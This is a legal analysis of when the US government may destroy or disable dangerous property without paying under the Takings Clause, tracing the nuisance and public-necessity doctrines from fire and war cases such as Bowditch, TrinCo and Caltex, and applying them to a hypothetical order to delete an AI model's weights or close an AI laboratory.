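# When the US government can destroy or disable dangerous property without paying for it

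## What the Takings Clause requires and why it has exceptions

The Takings Clause, the last clause of the Fifth Amendment, reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Under the clause, the government may take a farm for a road even if the owner objects, but must pay for it. The clause binds the federal government directly and the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. It covers land, movable goods and intangible rights, according to *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, a chronology of the cases by the Congressional Research Service.

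Courts have nevertheless allowed the government to destroy or disable property without paying for it, usually because the property was dangerous or impeded efforts to avert a disaster. Most of the cases concern houses, trees, fuel and liquor. The same law would govern an order to delete a dangerous artificial intelligence model or to shut down the company that built it.

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), courts leave out speculative uses of the property and generally award nothing for the indirect losses that follow a taking. But when the government took over a laundry plant during the Second World War, it had to pay for the customers the business lost in the meantime. In *Pung v. Isabella County*, decided in June 2026,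 the Supreme Court let local governments pay far less than market value for property they seize in tax foreclosures. In *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin attacked the ruling on the day it came out.

### The fairness principle

The principle that courts cite for the duty to pay comes from a dispute over unfinished navy boats. The Rice Shipbuilding Corporation defaulted on a contract to build 11 boats. As the contract allowed, the government then demanded title to ten unfinished hulls and the materials on hand, which it moved to shipyards in other states. Suppliers whom Rice had never paid held liens on the hulls and materials under Maine law, so they could have had the property sold to cover the debt. The liens still formally existed after the transfer, but they were worthless because nobody can enforce a lien against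 property of the United States without its consent.

In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens and had to pay for them. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government "from forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that "in all fairness and justice" the public as a whole should bear.

That sentence favours owners, and their lawyers often quote it. The rest of the opinion is more mixed. The government had argued that the liens were worthless because its own claim on the boats came first. Black replied that the liens were hard to value but had not been shown to be worthless. That reasoning would help the owner of any asset without a ready market. He also conceded that not every government act that destroys property is a taking, and he stressed that the United States was the "direct, positive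 beneficiary" of the suppliers' loss because it got the boats free of their claims. The government gains no such property when officials burn a building or erase a file. Justice John Marshall Harlan and two colleagues dissented even on the facts of *Armstrong*, because they thought the government could destroy the value of a lien without taking it.

### Physical and regulatory takings

In a physical taking, the government seizes, occupies or appropriates property, or lets somebody else do so. It must then almost always pay, however small the intrusion or good the reason. In 1982 the Supreme Court found a taking where a law made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings, even though the equipment took up only about one and a half cubic feet on each. In 2015 the Court applied the same duty to pay to movable goods, after raisin growers objected to handing part of their crop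 to the government.

A regulatory taking leaves the owner in possession but restricts how they may use the property. The Supreme Court first recognised regulatory takings in 1922, in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon*, a case about a ban on mining coal under houses. It held that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far". Before then, the Court asked whether a restriction fell within the state's power to protect the public, and generally upheld it. Some of the best-known precedents for not paying owners date from that earlier period, when the Court thought the clause covered much less than it does now.

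Courts use two tests to decide when a regulation goes far enough to be a taking. Under the total-loss rule of *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is a taking whatever its purpose, unless the law already limited the owner's title in that way. For lesser restrictions, courts weigh the three factors of *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the economic loss to the owner, the interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. In *Penn Central*, the city refused to let the owner build a 53-storey office building on top of Grand Central Terminal. The owner lost, partly because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station. The third factor is notoriously vague, and Micah Musser (2026) calls its meaning "often mysterious" in *AI Regulation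 and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*.

The rule for physical takings also applies when the government takes property through a regulation. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a state regulation that gave union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court treated it as a physical taking. It considered the essential question to be whether the government has taken property "for itself or someone else—by whatever means" or has only restricted how the owner uses it (quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 2021).

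Outright destruction fits neither description well. The government doesn't keep the property or give it to anyone else, but the owner has nothing left to use, even under restrictions. The owner will argue that this is the most complete taking possible, while the government will argue that it took nothing.

### Eminent domain and the police power

Eminent domain is the power to acquire private property for public use by paying for it. The police power is the general power to make and enforce laws that protect public health, safety and morals, so it covers building codes and quarantines as well as policing. Strictly speaking, it belongs to the states, but the federal government does similar things under powers listed in the Constitution, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. On the traditional account, a government uses eminent domain and pays the owner when it wants property because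 it is useful, but it uses the police power and pays nothing when it acts against property because it is harmful.

Whether a city must pay for a car it takes can depend on why it takes it. A city that takes a car for its own fleet must pay for it. But Chicago may take a car from a driver with as few as two unpaid parking tickets, sell it and keep the money without reducing the ticket debt. Ryan O'Donnell owed about $524 when the city towed his car and sold it for $273 as scrap, according to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's statement in the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 19 October. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, found no taking because the city was using its police power to enforce its traffic code.

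That is a fair account of why Chicago acted, but the city also ended up with the car and then the cash. Eminent domain works the same way, except that the government pays the owner. A government lawyer can describe almost any seizure as protecting the public, so if that description settled the case, the clause would bind only officials who worded their justifications carelessly. The 1982 cable law was also a valid regulation, and the landlord still won. Sotomayor agreed that the Court should not take the Chicago case, but wrote that she had "serious concerns" about the ruling. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) quotes her complaint that few of the lower courts' decisions explain where a police-power exception would come from.

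### Two reasons for not paying

A court that refuses payment therefore needs a reason beyond the label, and one such reason comes from nuisance law. A nuisance is a use or condition of property that unlawfully harms other people, and nobody has a right to maintain one. Suppose a tannery pours waste into a town's drinking water, which the law already forbids. An order to stop costs the tannery money but takes away no right it had. Lawyers call such limits background principles because existing law makes them part of ownership from the start.

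To win on this ground, a government has to point to a limit that already bound this particular owner. A legislature that bans something previously lawful is not obviously enforcing an old limit, and it cannot make the limit old by declaring it so. In *Armstrong*, the government made a related argument, suggesting that the suppliers' liens had always been subject to its right to take the boats under the shipbuilding contract. The Court disagreed because the suppliers had not been parties to the contract and their rights came from Maine law.

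Under the doctrine of public necessity, officials may destroy property to avert or contain an imminent disaster without compensating the owner. The owner bears the loss despite having had every right to the property and perhaps having done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), when it refused payment for oil depots that the army had destroyed ahead of an invasion.

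Defenders of the doctrine argue that officials who have to think about compensation may hesitate while the danger grows, and that the property was often doomed anyway. Neither argument fully justifies paying nothing. The treasury would pay rather than the officer, who could act at once and leave a court to decide the amount. If the property was doomed, that justifies a small award, but this argument doesn't apply to property that would have survived.

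Necessity is also hard to reconcile with *Armstrong*. Someone whose house the fire brigade blows up to save a town is clearly bearing a public burden alone. Justice William Douglas made much the same objection eight years before *Armstrong*, in his dissent in *Caltex*, arguing that when the government uses one person's property for the war effort, "the public purse, rather than the individual, should bear the loss". A dissent in the Supreme Court case *National Board of Young Men's Christian Assns. v. United States*, about buildings that the army occupied during riots in the Panama Canal Zone, repeated his words. The objection doesn't apply to nuisance law, because a polluter who has to stop polluting is not bearing anyone else's burden.

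What the government has to prove depends on which of these reasons it relies on. If it relies on nuisance, it must show that existing law already made the owner's use unlawful, but it doesn't have to show an emergency and can take years to act. If it relies on necessity, it can destroy even an innocent owner's property without paying, but only in response to an imminent danger. A government that deleted an AI model would probably argue both, and it could easily fail on both. The nuisance argument would fail if no existing law prohibited the owner's use of the model, however frightening the model was, and the necessity argument might fail because the danger was serious but not imminent.

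### Where the owner sues

An owner seeking a large sum from the United States must sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington under the Tucker Act, the statute that waives the federal government's immunity from such suits. Only the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit hears appeals from that court. The Federal Circuit's rule therefore matters most for a federal order against an AI company, at least until the Supreme Court settles the question. Decisions of other circuits may persuade the Federal Circuit's judges but do not bind them.

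The Court of Federal Claims can award money, but the Congressional Research Service explains that it generally cannot order the government to act or stop acting. A company that wanted to prevent the deletion of its model would have to go to a different court and argue something other than lack of payment, such as that no statute authorised the order. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), an owner can bring a takings claim against a town or city directly in federal district court. Federal courts would apply the Ninth Circuit's rule if San Francisco closed a laboratory, but the Federal Circuit's rule if the federal government closed it.

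### Model weights as property

A laboratory's buildings and computer chips are plainly property. Its most valuable possession may be its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Musser explains why the law probably protects weights as trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company keeps confidential. Copyright requires a human author, and weights are produced by a mathematical process. Patents protect only inventions specific enough to define in an application, and it is unclear whether the Takings Clause covers patents at all. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), however, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are private property under the clause, and that the government could owe compensation for using or disclosing pesticide data that a company had submitted while a statute promised confidentiality.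 That case concerned the use and disclosure of a secret, not its erasure. A company that publishes its weights also loses trade secret protection for them. And when the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, the two judges in the majority disagreed on whether the total-loss rule applies to anything except land. The rest of this report assumes that weights a company keeps secret are private property under the clause, although this is not settled law.

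On that assumption, the government would seem at first to owe compensation if it ordered a company to delete a dangerous model's weights or close the laboratory that trained it. For a leading AI company, that could mean many billions of dollars. The owner would start with *Armstrong*, and the government would respond with nuisance and necessity, arguing that it owes nothing.

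## Property destroyed to stop a fire: Bowditch v. Boston and its descendants

The doctrine of public necessity is older than the Takings Clause. In 1606 English judges wrote that if a house is on fire, people may pull down the one next to it to save the town, and nobody can sue them for it. American courts adopted the rule, and lawyers who argue that the government need not pay still rely on three of the early cases.

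### Three early cases

The dispute in the oldest of these cases began in April 1777, when Congress expected the British army to take Philadelphia and wanted to keep the British from seizing the city's provisions. Pennsylvania's Board of War moved large quantities of private goods to Chestnut Hill, outside the city, including 323 barrels of flour belonging to a man named Sparhawk. The keepers gave the owners receipts promising to return the goods. The British came later than expected, so many owners got their property back in time, but the army then captured the depot and 227 of Sparhawk's barrels. He billed the state about £919, including interest, and its Comptroller General refused to pay.

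In *Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected Sparhawk's appeal. Chief Justice Thomas McKean wrote that Congress could lawfully move supplies that might help the enemy, that "the rights of necessity, form a part of our law", and that Sparhawk was owed nothing. He supported this with a story from the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the Lord Mayor would not order the demolition of forty wooden houses, or the removal of furniture belonging to lawyers who were out of town, because he feared a trespass suit. Half the city burned, and McKean called this "a memorable instance of folly" because, in his view, the mayor would have had a complete defence.

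*Respublica v. Sparhawk* is an awkward precedent for destroying property because the state had only moved the flour, which the enemy then took. McKean had a second reason for ruling against Sparhawk. The Comptroller General could settle claims for services, money advanced and articles furnished, but he had no power to award damages for military losses, so a court hearing an appeal from him lacked that power too.

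*Surocco v. Geary* (1853) did involve deliberate destruction. During a fire in San Francisco on 24 December 1849, John Geary, the city's alcalde (its chief magistrate), had the plaintiffs' house blown up while they were carrying out their goods. They could otherwise have saved more of the goods, perhaps all. They sued Geary himself and won at trial, but the California Supreme Court reversed. The fire had burned across the site and beyond it, so the house would have been lost anyway. That reasoning doesn't cover the goods, but the court refused payment for them too, because they were subject to the same necessity as the house. It added that anyone who demolished a building without apparent or actual necessity would be liable for trespass, and it hoped the legislature would arrange compensation.

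Massachusetts already had such a law when much of central Boston burned on the night of 9 November 1872. Charles Hall leased part of a building near the flames, where he kept fixtures, merchandise and tools worth $60,000. His lease was worth another $10,000. Three fire engineers, officers of the city's fire department, ordered the building demolished. Crews blew it up, which stopped the fire. Hall went bankrupt, and Bowditch, who was collecting Hall's assets for his creditors, sued the city.

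The Massachusetts statute entitled an owner to reasonable compensation if the demolition stopped the fire, or if the fire stopped before it reached the building. Hall's loss seemed to qualify, but Boston's ordinance also required a joint order from at least three engineers, including the chief engineer if he was present. Bowditch lost in the U.S. Supreme Court because the chief was at the fire and Bowditch could not prove that the chief and at least two other engineers had jointly ordered the demolition. Lawyers often date the case, *Bowditch v. Boston*, to 1879, but the Court decided it in April 1880.

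The passage that later courts quote explains why he had only the statute to rely on. At common law, the Court wrote, anyone could destroy property when truly necessary to stop a fire, with "no remedy for the owner". The statute therefore gave owners "a bounty", which they could claim only on its exact terms. Hall's creditors could not hold the city responsible in another way, because Massachusetts judges had explained in *Fisher v. City of Boston* that fire engineers were public officers rather than the city's agents, and that a city was liable for their acts only where the demolition statute applied. In *Farmer v. City of Portland* (1873), the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine also said that the common law justified pulling down a building in a fire and gave the owner no compensation.

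### A defence to trespass or a limit on the Constitution

Critics deny that these cases support an exception to the Takings Clause. When an official blew up a house in 1849, the owner's usual remedy was to sue that official for trespass. Necessity was a defence because it showed that the official had done nothing wrong. But the Takings Clause requires payment for lawful acts too, so even if Geary committed no trespass, the public may still have owed Surocco compensation. The defence also protected private neighbours who pulled down houses, though the Takings Clause has never applied to them.

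None of the three courts interpreted the Fifth Amendment. Pennsylvania's court decided *Sparhawk* three years before the states ratified the amendment. In *Bowditch*, the Supreme Court wrote that the case raised only "questions of local law" and the subject was "wholly beyond the sphere of Federal authority". The amendment's takings clause did not yet bind states and cities. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited *Bowditch* in *Pennsylvania Coal* in 1922 and wondered whether such cases rested "as much upon tradition as upon principle". Two federal appeals judges recently raised the objection again in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, one of several cases about property that police wrecked while pursuing suspects.

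Defenders of the exception respond partly by citing historical practice. *Fifth Circuit Rejects Takings Claim Under "Necessity Exception"* (2024), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Baker*, lists some of the history that the court relied on. In 1822 Congress refused to pay for a plantation that American troops had destroyed during the British invasion of Louisiana. Courts in Minnesota and Iowa refused payment for buildings demolished during town fires. According to the comment, until the late nineteenth century owners who wanted compensation under state law normally had to sue an individual. Defenders can therefore argue that, in practice, whether an owner got any money depended on whether that individual had a defence to trespass.

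*Surocco* helps the defenders more than critics usually admit. The plaintiffs invoked the takings clause in California's constitution, and the court held that destroying a house to stop a fire is not a taking for public use. It reasoned that the destruction benefited individuals or the city, but "not properly" the state. That is a poor reason, because it would also let a city seize land for a park without paying.

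A better answer treats necessity as a background principle of property law. If owners never had a right to payment for a house in the path of a fire, the government takes nothing from them by pulling it down. The Supreme Court suggested this in a footnote to *Lucas* that cited *Bowditch*. Critics can reply that the common law shielded the person who destroyed the house but did not limit the owner's title, and that is the better reading of *Bowditch*. But in *Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court relied on the fire cases to refuse payment under the Fifth Amendment, and lower courts cannot ignore that decision. For now, an owner is more likely to persuade a court that the exception is narrow than that it doesn't exist.

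### Whether paying makes officials hesitate

McKean's story about the Lord Mayor is the classic illustration of the argument that officials will hesitate to destroy property if they fear having to pay for it. The mayor feared for his own money, but owners now usually sue the government instead, so the *Harvard Law Review* comment calls the argument "largely outmoded". That goes a little too far, because a fire chief still answers to a council with a budget, and a small town might struggle to pay for a whole street. One fire proves little, but Boston's engineers acted quickly to blow up Hall's building under a statute that promised compensation to owners, even though the public might have to pay.

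If the government doesn't have to pay for a neighbour's timber, its crews have a financial reason to burn that timber instead of the government's own. They may also destroy more than they need to, since the extra acres cost the agency nothing. Having to pay compensation would make the agency take the owner's loss into account. The incentives created by not paying worried the judges in the leading modern case, which arose from a fire in a California forest.

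### The burned timber in TrinCo

In June 2008 a group of wildfires called the Iron Complex broke out in the Shasta-Trinity National Forest. TrinCo Investment Company and a trustee, Kathleen Rose, owned timberland surrounded by or next to the forest. That July and August, Forest Service crews lit fires on and beside this land to burn off timber that might feed the wildfire. The owners alleged that these fires destroyed 1,782 acres of saleable timber worth about $6.6 million, and that the wildfire would never have reached those acres.

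The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the suit on the theory that necessity covers anything the government does to fight a fire. The Federal Circuit reversed in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), holding that the government must show an actual emergency, an imminent danger and a response that was actually necessary. The government bears this burden because necessity is a defence.

The court did not think the owners' allegations described a danger like a fire in a crowded city or the approach of an enemy army. Only about 2% of the 2.1-million-acre forest was burning when the crews lit their fires. The court questioned why the Forest Service had burned private timber when it had so much of its own, and wrote that it would be "remarkable" if the government could avoid paying where it could "just as easily" have used its own property. So a reasonable alternative weakens the defence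 even when the emergency is real.

The ruling established what the government has to prove, but at that stage the judges had to assume that the owners' account was true. On remand, in *TrinCo Investment Company et al v. USA* (2017), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found too many factual disputes to rule for either side without a trial. The parties ended the case by agreement in 2019, shortly before the trial, so no court decided whether the burning was necessary.

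*TrinCo* also left open whether the government can avoid paying only if the property was already doomed. The California court relied on that fact in *Surocco*, and the dissenting judges in *Baker* thought the older cases had excused officials only for hastening a loss that was coming anyway. *Bowditch* doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because nobody can be sure what would have happened to Hall's stock if the demolition hadn't stopped the fire. The Massachusetts statute dealt with this problem sensibly by compensating owners if destroying their building stopped the fire and saved the neighbours, but not if the fire burned on past the site, since the building would then have burned anyway.

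Courts also have to decide how closely to review an official's judgement. In *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (1847), a New Jersey case about the New York fire of 1835, a judge explained that ordinary citizens who destroyed a building risked liability if they were wrong that it was necessary, but a New York statute had made the judgement of certain officers conclusive. Under *TrinCo*, courts defer less to officials and can examine both the danger and the alternatives. Alaska's Supreme Court took a middle course in *Brewer v. State* (2014). It held that judges should assess necessity as it appeared at the moment of the taking, without reviewing whether earlier firefighting policies were wise.

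### Proving that the government caused the loss

Since *TrinCo*, the government has also won wildfire cases on causation. An owner must prove that the government caused the loss before the court needs to consider necessity, and causation has been very hard to prove.

Two Montana ranches sued the United States for compensation after a specialist crew burned some of their grazing land and timber to contain the 2017 Alice Creek Fire. They argued that the crew had sacrificed their property to protect homes, a highway, power lines, a jet-fuel depot and a missile silo. In *McDonough Family Land, LP v. United States* (2025), Judge Elaine Kaplan of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled against them after a four-day trial. She held that the ranches had to show they would have lost less if the government had done nothing about the fire from the day it started, with no water drops or bulldozed firebreaks.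 Showing that the land would have survived without the deliberate burns was not enough.

They had no expert evidence on that point, because their fire expert had considered only whether the burns were a "substantial factor" in the damage, a looser standard that Kaplan rejected. She also found that the burns had helped save one ranch's hunting lodges. She therefore did not reach the necessity defence.

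This test is close to asking whether the property was doomed, except that the owner must prove it wasn't. An owner can also lose under this test even when the property was plainly sacrificed for others. Suppose water drops save a ranch from a wildfire on Monday, and a crew burns it on Tuesday to protect a highway. The rancher loses if the ranch would have burned on Monday without the water drops. The government can fairly say that an owner shouldn't accept the benefits of firefighting and then bill it for the damage. But the rancher's land was safe on Tuesday morning, and the public then used it to protect a road. The ranches appealed, and the Federal Circuit had not ruled by late August 2026.

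Other cases are waiting for that decision, including one over the Chetco Bar Fire. Lightning started the fire in an Oregon wilderness in June 2017, and it eventually burned 191,197 acres, including about 14,000 acres of private land. It spread slowly for weeks, until hot, dry winds drove it from 8,500 acres to more than 91,000 in four days, while crews lit defensive fires around a historic cabin, an inn and a group of homes. Three families and two timber companies sued, claiming that the Forest Service had let the fire burn for the ecological benefits and that the defensive fires had spread to their property.

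On 25 August 2026, in *Chetco Resources, LLC v. United States*, Senior Judge Loren Smith rejected the claim that the government had let the fire burn. He held that a taking requires an affirmative act and that failing to put out a natural fire is not one. He also found that the owners had misrepresented some of the documents they relied on, and that the Forest Service had begun fighting the fire within ninety minutes of its discovery. He postponed both his decision on the defensive fires of 18–20 August and a trial planned for December until the Federal Circuit decides the ranches' appeal.

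The rule about affirmative acts strengthens the incentive argument. Under modern takings law, the owners whose houses burned while the Lord Mayor of London hesitated would have had no claim, but if he had pulled down the forty houses, their owners could at least have sued. An agency worried about takings claims is therefore safer doing nothing, unless necessity protects it when it acts.

### Treating fires like floods

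The law on wildfires is muddled enough that some lawyers want to replace it. In *Of Fires and Floods* (2026), William Shapiro, who worked at the Justice Department from 2001 to 2025, proposes that courts judge wildfire claims as they judge claims about temporary flooding. He counts more than $1.7 billion in pending wildfire claims, though over $1.6 billion of that comes from a single suit over a 2022 fire in New Mexico. He expects more claims as fires grow larger.

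The existing test comes from *Cary v. United States* (2009), a case about a 2003 fire near San Diego that a lost hunter started as a distress signal. Homeowners argued that decades of putting out small fires had left the forest full of fuel. The Federal Circuit ruled against them, requiring owners to show that their loss was the foreseeable result of government action, and that the government either gained a benefit at their expense or deprived them of their property for an extended period. The judges thought a fire that had "come and gone" did not meet this standard. Three years later, however, the Supreme Court held in *Arkansas Game & Fish Commission v. United States* that even temporary flooding could be a taking.

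In flood cases, courts consider how long the water stayed, how much harm it did, and whether the government intended or could have foreseen the flooding. They also consider the character of the land and what its owner could reasonably expect. Shapiro would apply these factors to fires and add the character of the government's action, including whether crews followed their own protocols or took unnecessary risks. Owners would first have to prove that they would have been better off with no firefighting at all. Even if they then won on the factors, the government could plead necessity.

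Shapiro's proposal would help owners by ending the suggestion in *Cary* that a single fire can never be a taking. But people who bought land in a forest with a history of large fires would find it harder to argue that they expected to be safe, and Shapiro treats that expectation as the second most important factor, after foreseeability. His approach makes most sense when a defensive fire escapes, or when wind and government action together cause the damage, because a court then has to separate the two. It is less persuasive when a crew deliberately burns timber on private land. The government's intention is then obvious, and the owner has the same complaint as Hall did in Boston, that the public used his property to save someone else's.

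## Oil depots destroyed before an invading army: United States v. Caltex

In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the Supreme Court drew a Fifth Amendment rule from the old fire cases and held that the government did not have to pay for oil depots the army had destroyed in Manila. The case is the strongest precedent a government has for destroying an innocent owner's property without paying.

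### Manila, December 1941

Three oil companies, Caltex, Shell and Standard-Vacuum, owned terminals in the Pandacan district of Manila, with wharves, pumps, pipelines, storage tanks and warehouses. They unloaded petroleum there and distributed it throughout the Philippines, then under American sovereignty. The army had too little storage of its own to fight a war in the islands. It planned to draw on the companies' stocks in an emergency, and the companies cooperated by keeping enough fuel on hand, according to the U.S. Court of Claims in *Caltex (Philippines), Inc. v. United States* (1951).

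News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila early on 8 December 1941, and Japanese aircraft attacked the Philippines the same day. On 12 December the army posted a control officer to the terminals. The companies' employees kept running them, but the army took most of the fuel and allowed civilian sales only to essential users such as ambulances and the fire department. Army officers also tried to lease the terminals, but the Japanese advanced too quickly for the parties to complete the leases.

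On 23 December the commanding general ordered all his troops on Luzon, the island where Manila lies, to withdraw to the Bataan peninsula. Two days later he declared Manila an open city, meaning the army would not defend it. The same day his chief engineer wrote to each company that the Pandacan depots "are requisitioned by the U. S. Army" and that the army would handle any destruction. This partly suited the companies because their managers did not want to answer to the Japanese for blowing up the tanks themselves. The army commissioned one company's engineer as a first lieutenant and ordered him on 26 December to prepare the demolition. He met the companies' representatives the next day, while enemy planes were bombing the area. Caltex's representatives insisted on a receipt for the terminal and its stocks and received one written in pencil.

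Over the next four days, US soldiers moved useful fuel to the troops and laid explosives. At 5:40 p.m. on 31 December, as Japanese troops were entering Manila, the US soldiers blew up the terminals and destroyed the remaining fuel.

After the war, the government paid for the companies' transport equipment and all the petroleum, including what the army had destroyed on the last day. It refused to pay for the terminals, arguing that it had taken them only to keep them from the enemy. But the army had destroyed the remaining petroleum for the same reason, so the government's payments did not match the distinction it asked the courts to draw.

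### The companies win in the Court of Claims

The Court of Claims, which then heard money claims against the United States, ruled for the companies by three votes to two. Judge Howell first held that the army's supervision of the terminals before 27 December was not a taking. In an earlier case involving Safeway, army meat inspectors had about as much control over a slaughterhouse, and nobody had argued that the government had taken it.

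He then held that blowing up the terminals was a public use of them. His main precedent was *Grant v. United States*, in which the same court had required payment for a flour mill and other buildings that Union forces burned in Tucson at the start of the Civil War. Those forces were in immediate danger. A Confederate flag was flying in the town, armed residents were threatening to attack, and the soldiers made Grant leave only half an hour before they set the fire. The judges in *Grant* had reasoned that keeping supplies from an enemy was nearly as important as feeding one's own troops, so destroying the mill for that purpose was a public use.

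Howell admitted that *Bowditch* seemed to point the other way, but he thought English common-law precedents could not override the Fifth Amendment. He also compared the companies' loss with other burdens of war, which Congress imposes by taxing people under uniform rules and drafting soldiers by lot. In his view, destroying particular terminals without payment was as unconstitutional as taxing a named individual. He thought the nearness of the enemy had made the demolition lawful and might reduce the award, but the government still had to pay something.

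### How the Supreme Court reversed the ruling

On 8 December 1952, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two, in an opinion by Chief Justice Fred Vinson. The companies did not dispute the army's right to destroy the terminals, and they accepted that no taking had occurred before 27 December. They argued only that the army had to pay for what it destroyed, relying mainly on two nineteenth-century decisions.

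*Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852) arose during the war with Mexico. Harmony, a New York merchant, was following the American army through northern Mexico and selling goods with its permission. He decided to go no further when Colonel Doniphan was about to march some 300 miles to the city of Chihuahua, but Doniphan had Colonel Mitchell force him to come with his wagons, mules and merchandise. Harmony lost nearly all his mules on the march and in a battle. The Mexican authorities confiscated the merchandise after the Americans left the city.

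Harmony sued Mitchell and won. One of Mitchell's defences was that he had acted to keep the goods from the enemy. Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed that an officer may seize or destroy property for that reason, but only if the danger is "immediate and impending", and the jury had found no such danger. Taney added that when the danger justifies the officer's action, the government is "bound to make full compensation to the owner".

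During the Civil War, the army pressed three steamboats into service, citing "imperative military necessity", and later returned them. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $41,355 to their owner because the government had impliedly promised to pay for using them. The Court also repeated Taney's rule about full compensation in a passage on emergencies in which the army might use, seize or destroy private property.

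Vinson conceded that the two opinions lent the companies "some support", but he thought the language in them was "far broader than the holdings". The army had taken Harmony's wagons and Russell's steamboats to use them, but at Pandacan it only wanted to stop the enemy from using the terminals. Limiting a precedent to its holding in this way is legitimate. Taney did not need to decide what the government owed for destroyed property, because Harmony had sued an officer over property that the army had taken along with it.

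Vinson set aside the broad language in those opinions but relied on equally broad language in *United States v. Pacific Railroad* (1887). In October 1864 a Confederate force invaded Missouri and advanced towards St. Louis. Thirteen of the railroad's bridges were destroyed during the invasion, some on the orders of the Union commander, who wanted to slow the enemy. The government rebuilt four of the bridges for its own military purposes at a cost of $181,548.89. After the war, it tried to set that cost against the $136,196.98 it owed the railroad for carrying passengers and freight. The Supreme Court held that the government could not charge the railroad for works the army had built for itself.

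The railroad was not asking for compensation for the lost bridges, but Justice Stephen Field wrote anyway that such losses "had to be borne by the sufferers alone". The court did not need this remark to decide the case, so the remark is dictum, which later courts need not follow.

Field's authorities were weaker than he made them sound. He quoted Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century writer on international law, who thought the state need not pay for accidents of battle such as damage from artillery. But Vattel also wrote that the state should pay when it deliberately destroys a person's storehouses to keep them from the enemy, which is much like what happened at Pandacan. Field also relied on the claim of J. Milton Best, whose house in Paducah, Kentucky, Union troops burned in 1864 so that Confederate sharpshooters could not fire from it again. Both houses of Congress voted to pay Best.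 He got nothing because President Ulysses Grant vetoed the bill, which is poor evidence of a settled principle. The Court of Claims had noticed both problems in 1951.

Vinson wrote in *Caltex* that whether or not the principle Field stated in 1887 was dictum then, "we hold that it is law today." He thought the principle was old and cited *Bowditch* and *Sparhawk* for it, but he did not answer Howell's point that those cases concerned the common law rather than the Constitution.

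The companies had stressed that the army "requisitioned" the terminals, controlled them for several days and destroyed them after "deliberation". Vinson accepted that these words might be accurate but denied that they settled the legal consequences. He saw the requisition as simply an order to evacuate premises that the army was about to demolish. He was right to give the planning little weight. If the government had to pay for a carefully prepared demolition but not for a chaotic one, the army would have a reason to prepare badly. The formal requisition is harder to dismiss, because it is how an army ordinarily takes property that it expects to pay for.

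Vinson also thought it made no difference that the army destroyed the terminals before it withdrew. If it had waited until after the retreat, he wrote, the companies would "certainly have no claims to compensation", and he saw no reason to treat prompt action less favourably. Lawyers remember the case for his point that the property "was destroyed, not appropriated for subsequent use." He also wrote that the Fifth Amendment was "no comprehensive promise" to compensate everyone who suffers in a war.

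But he ended more cautiously, writing that "no rigid rules" separated the losses the government must pay for from the rest, and that courts must judge each case on its own facts. A government that relies on *Caltex* therefore has to show that the facts of its case resemble those in Manila.

### Douglas's dissent

Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black, who later wrote the Court's opinion in *Armstrong*. Douglas had no doubt that the army could choose these terminals for destruction. But he thought it had appropriated them for the war effort as clearly as if it had requisitioned food or animals, so the public should bear the cost.

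Douglas also observed that the army did not destroy the terminals for being "in the nature of a public nuisance". The companies were running lawful businesses that the army itself depended on, and the terminals became dangerous only because the Japanese were about to capture them. Douglas's remark implies that he might have accepted non-payment if the terminals had been harming the neighbours. Vinson did not suggest they were, and wrote that "the fortunes of war" had made them a potential weapon. An owner therefore cannot distinguish *Caltex* merely by proving it did nothing wrong, because the oil companies had done nothing wrong either.

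### How much depended on imminent capture

The Americans destroyed the terminals because the Japanese army was approaching, which is also why the US Army could not arrange a purchase first. It probably did not matter that the demolition took place in the last hours. By 27 December the troops were withdrawing and nobody intended to defend Manila. If the engineers had finished early and blown up the terminals that evening, Vinson's reasoning would still have applied.

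The case would have been harder if the army had destroyed the terminals on 12 December. It was still using them then and hoping to lease them, and the loss of Manila was a risk but not yet firmly expected. The companies could have quoted Taney's requirement of an immediate danger. Vinson rejected Taney's broad language about compensation but not that requirement, and his own opinion refers to the enemy's "impending seizure" of the terminals. The Federal Circuit made imminence part of the necessity defence in *TrinCo*. The Court in *Caltex* did not decide whether the government must pay for property it destroys weeks early as a precaution.

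It is less clear whether the result in *Caltex* depended on there being a war. The more natural reading is that it did not, because Vinson justified the rule by the fire cases, which arose in peacetime, and the Federal Circuit treated war and fire as examples of the same defence in *TrinCo*. But Vinson's opinion refers often to war and its burdens, and a court could confine it to military operations. In peacetime, the government would still have to prove an emergency as pressing as the one in Manila, without the special deference that judges give to commanders in the field.

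The government must still pay for some of the property it takes during a war. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that owners had won claims over physical takings on the home front in wartime. Courts had been much more willing to reject claims about regulation, such as temporary orders to close mines.

### The distinction between destroying and using

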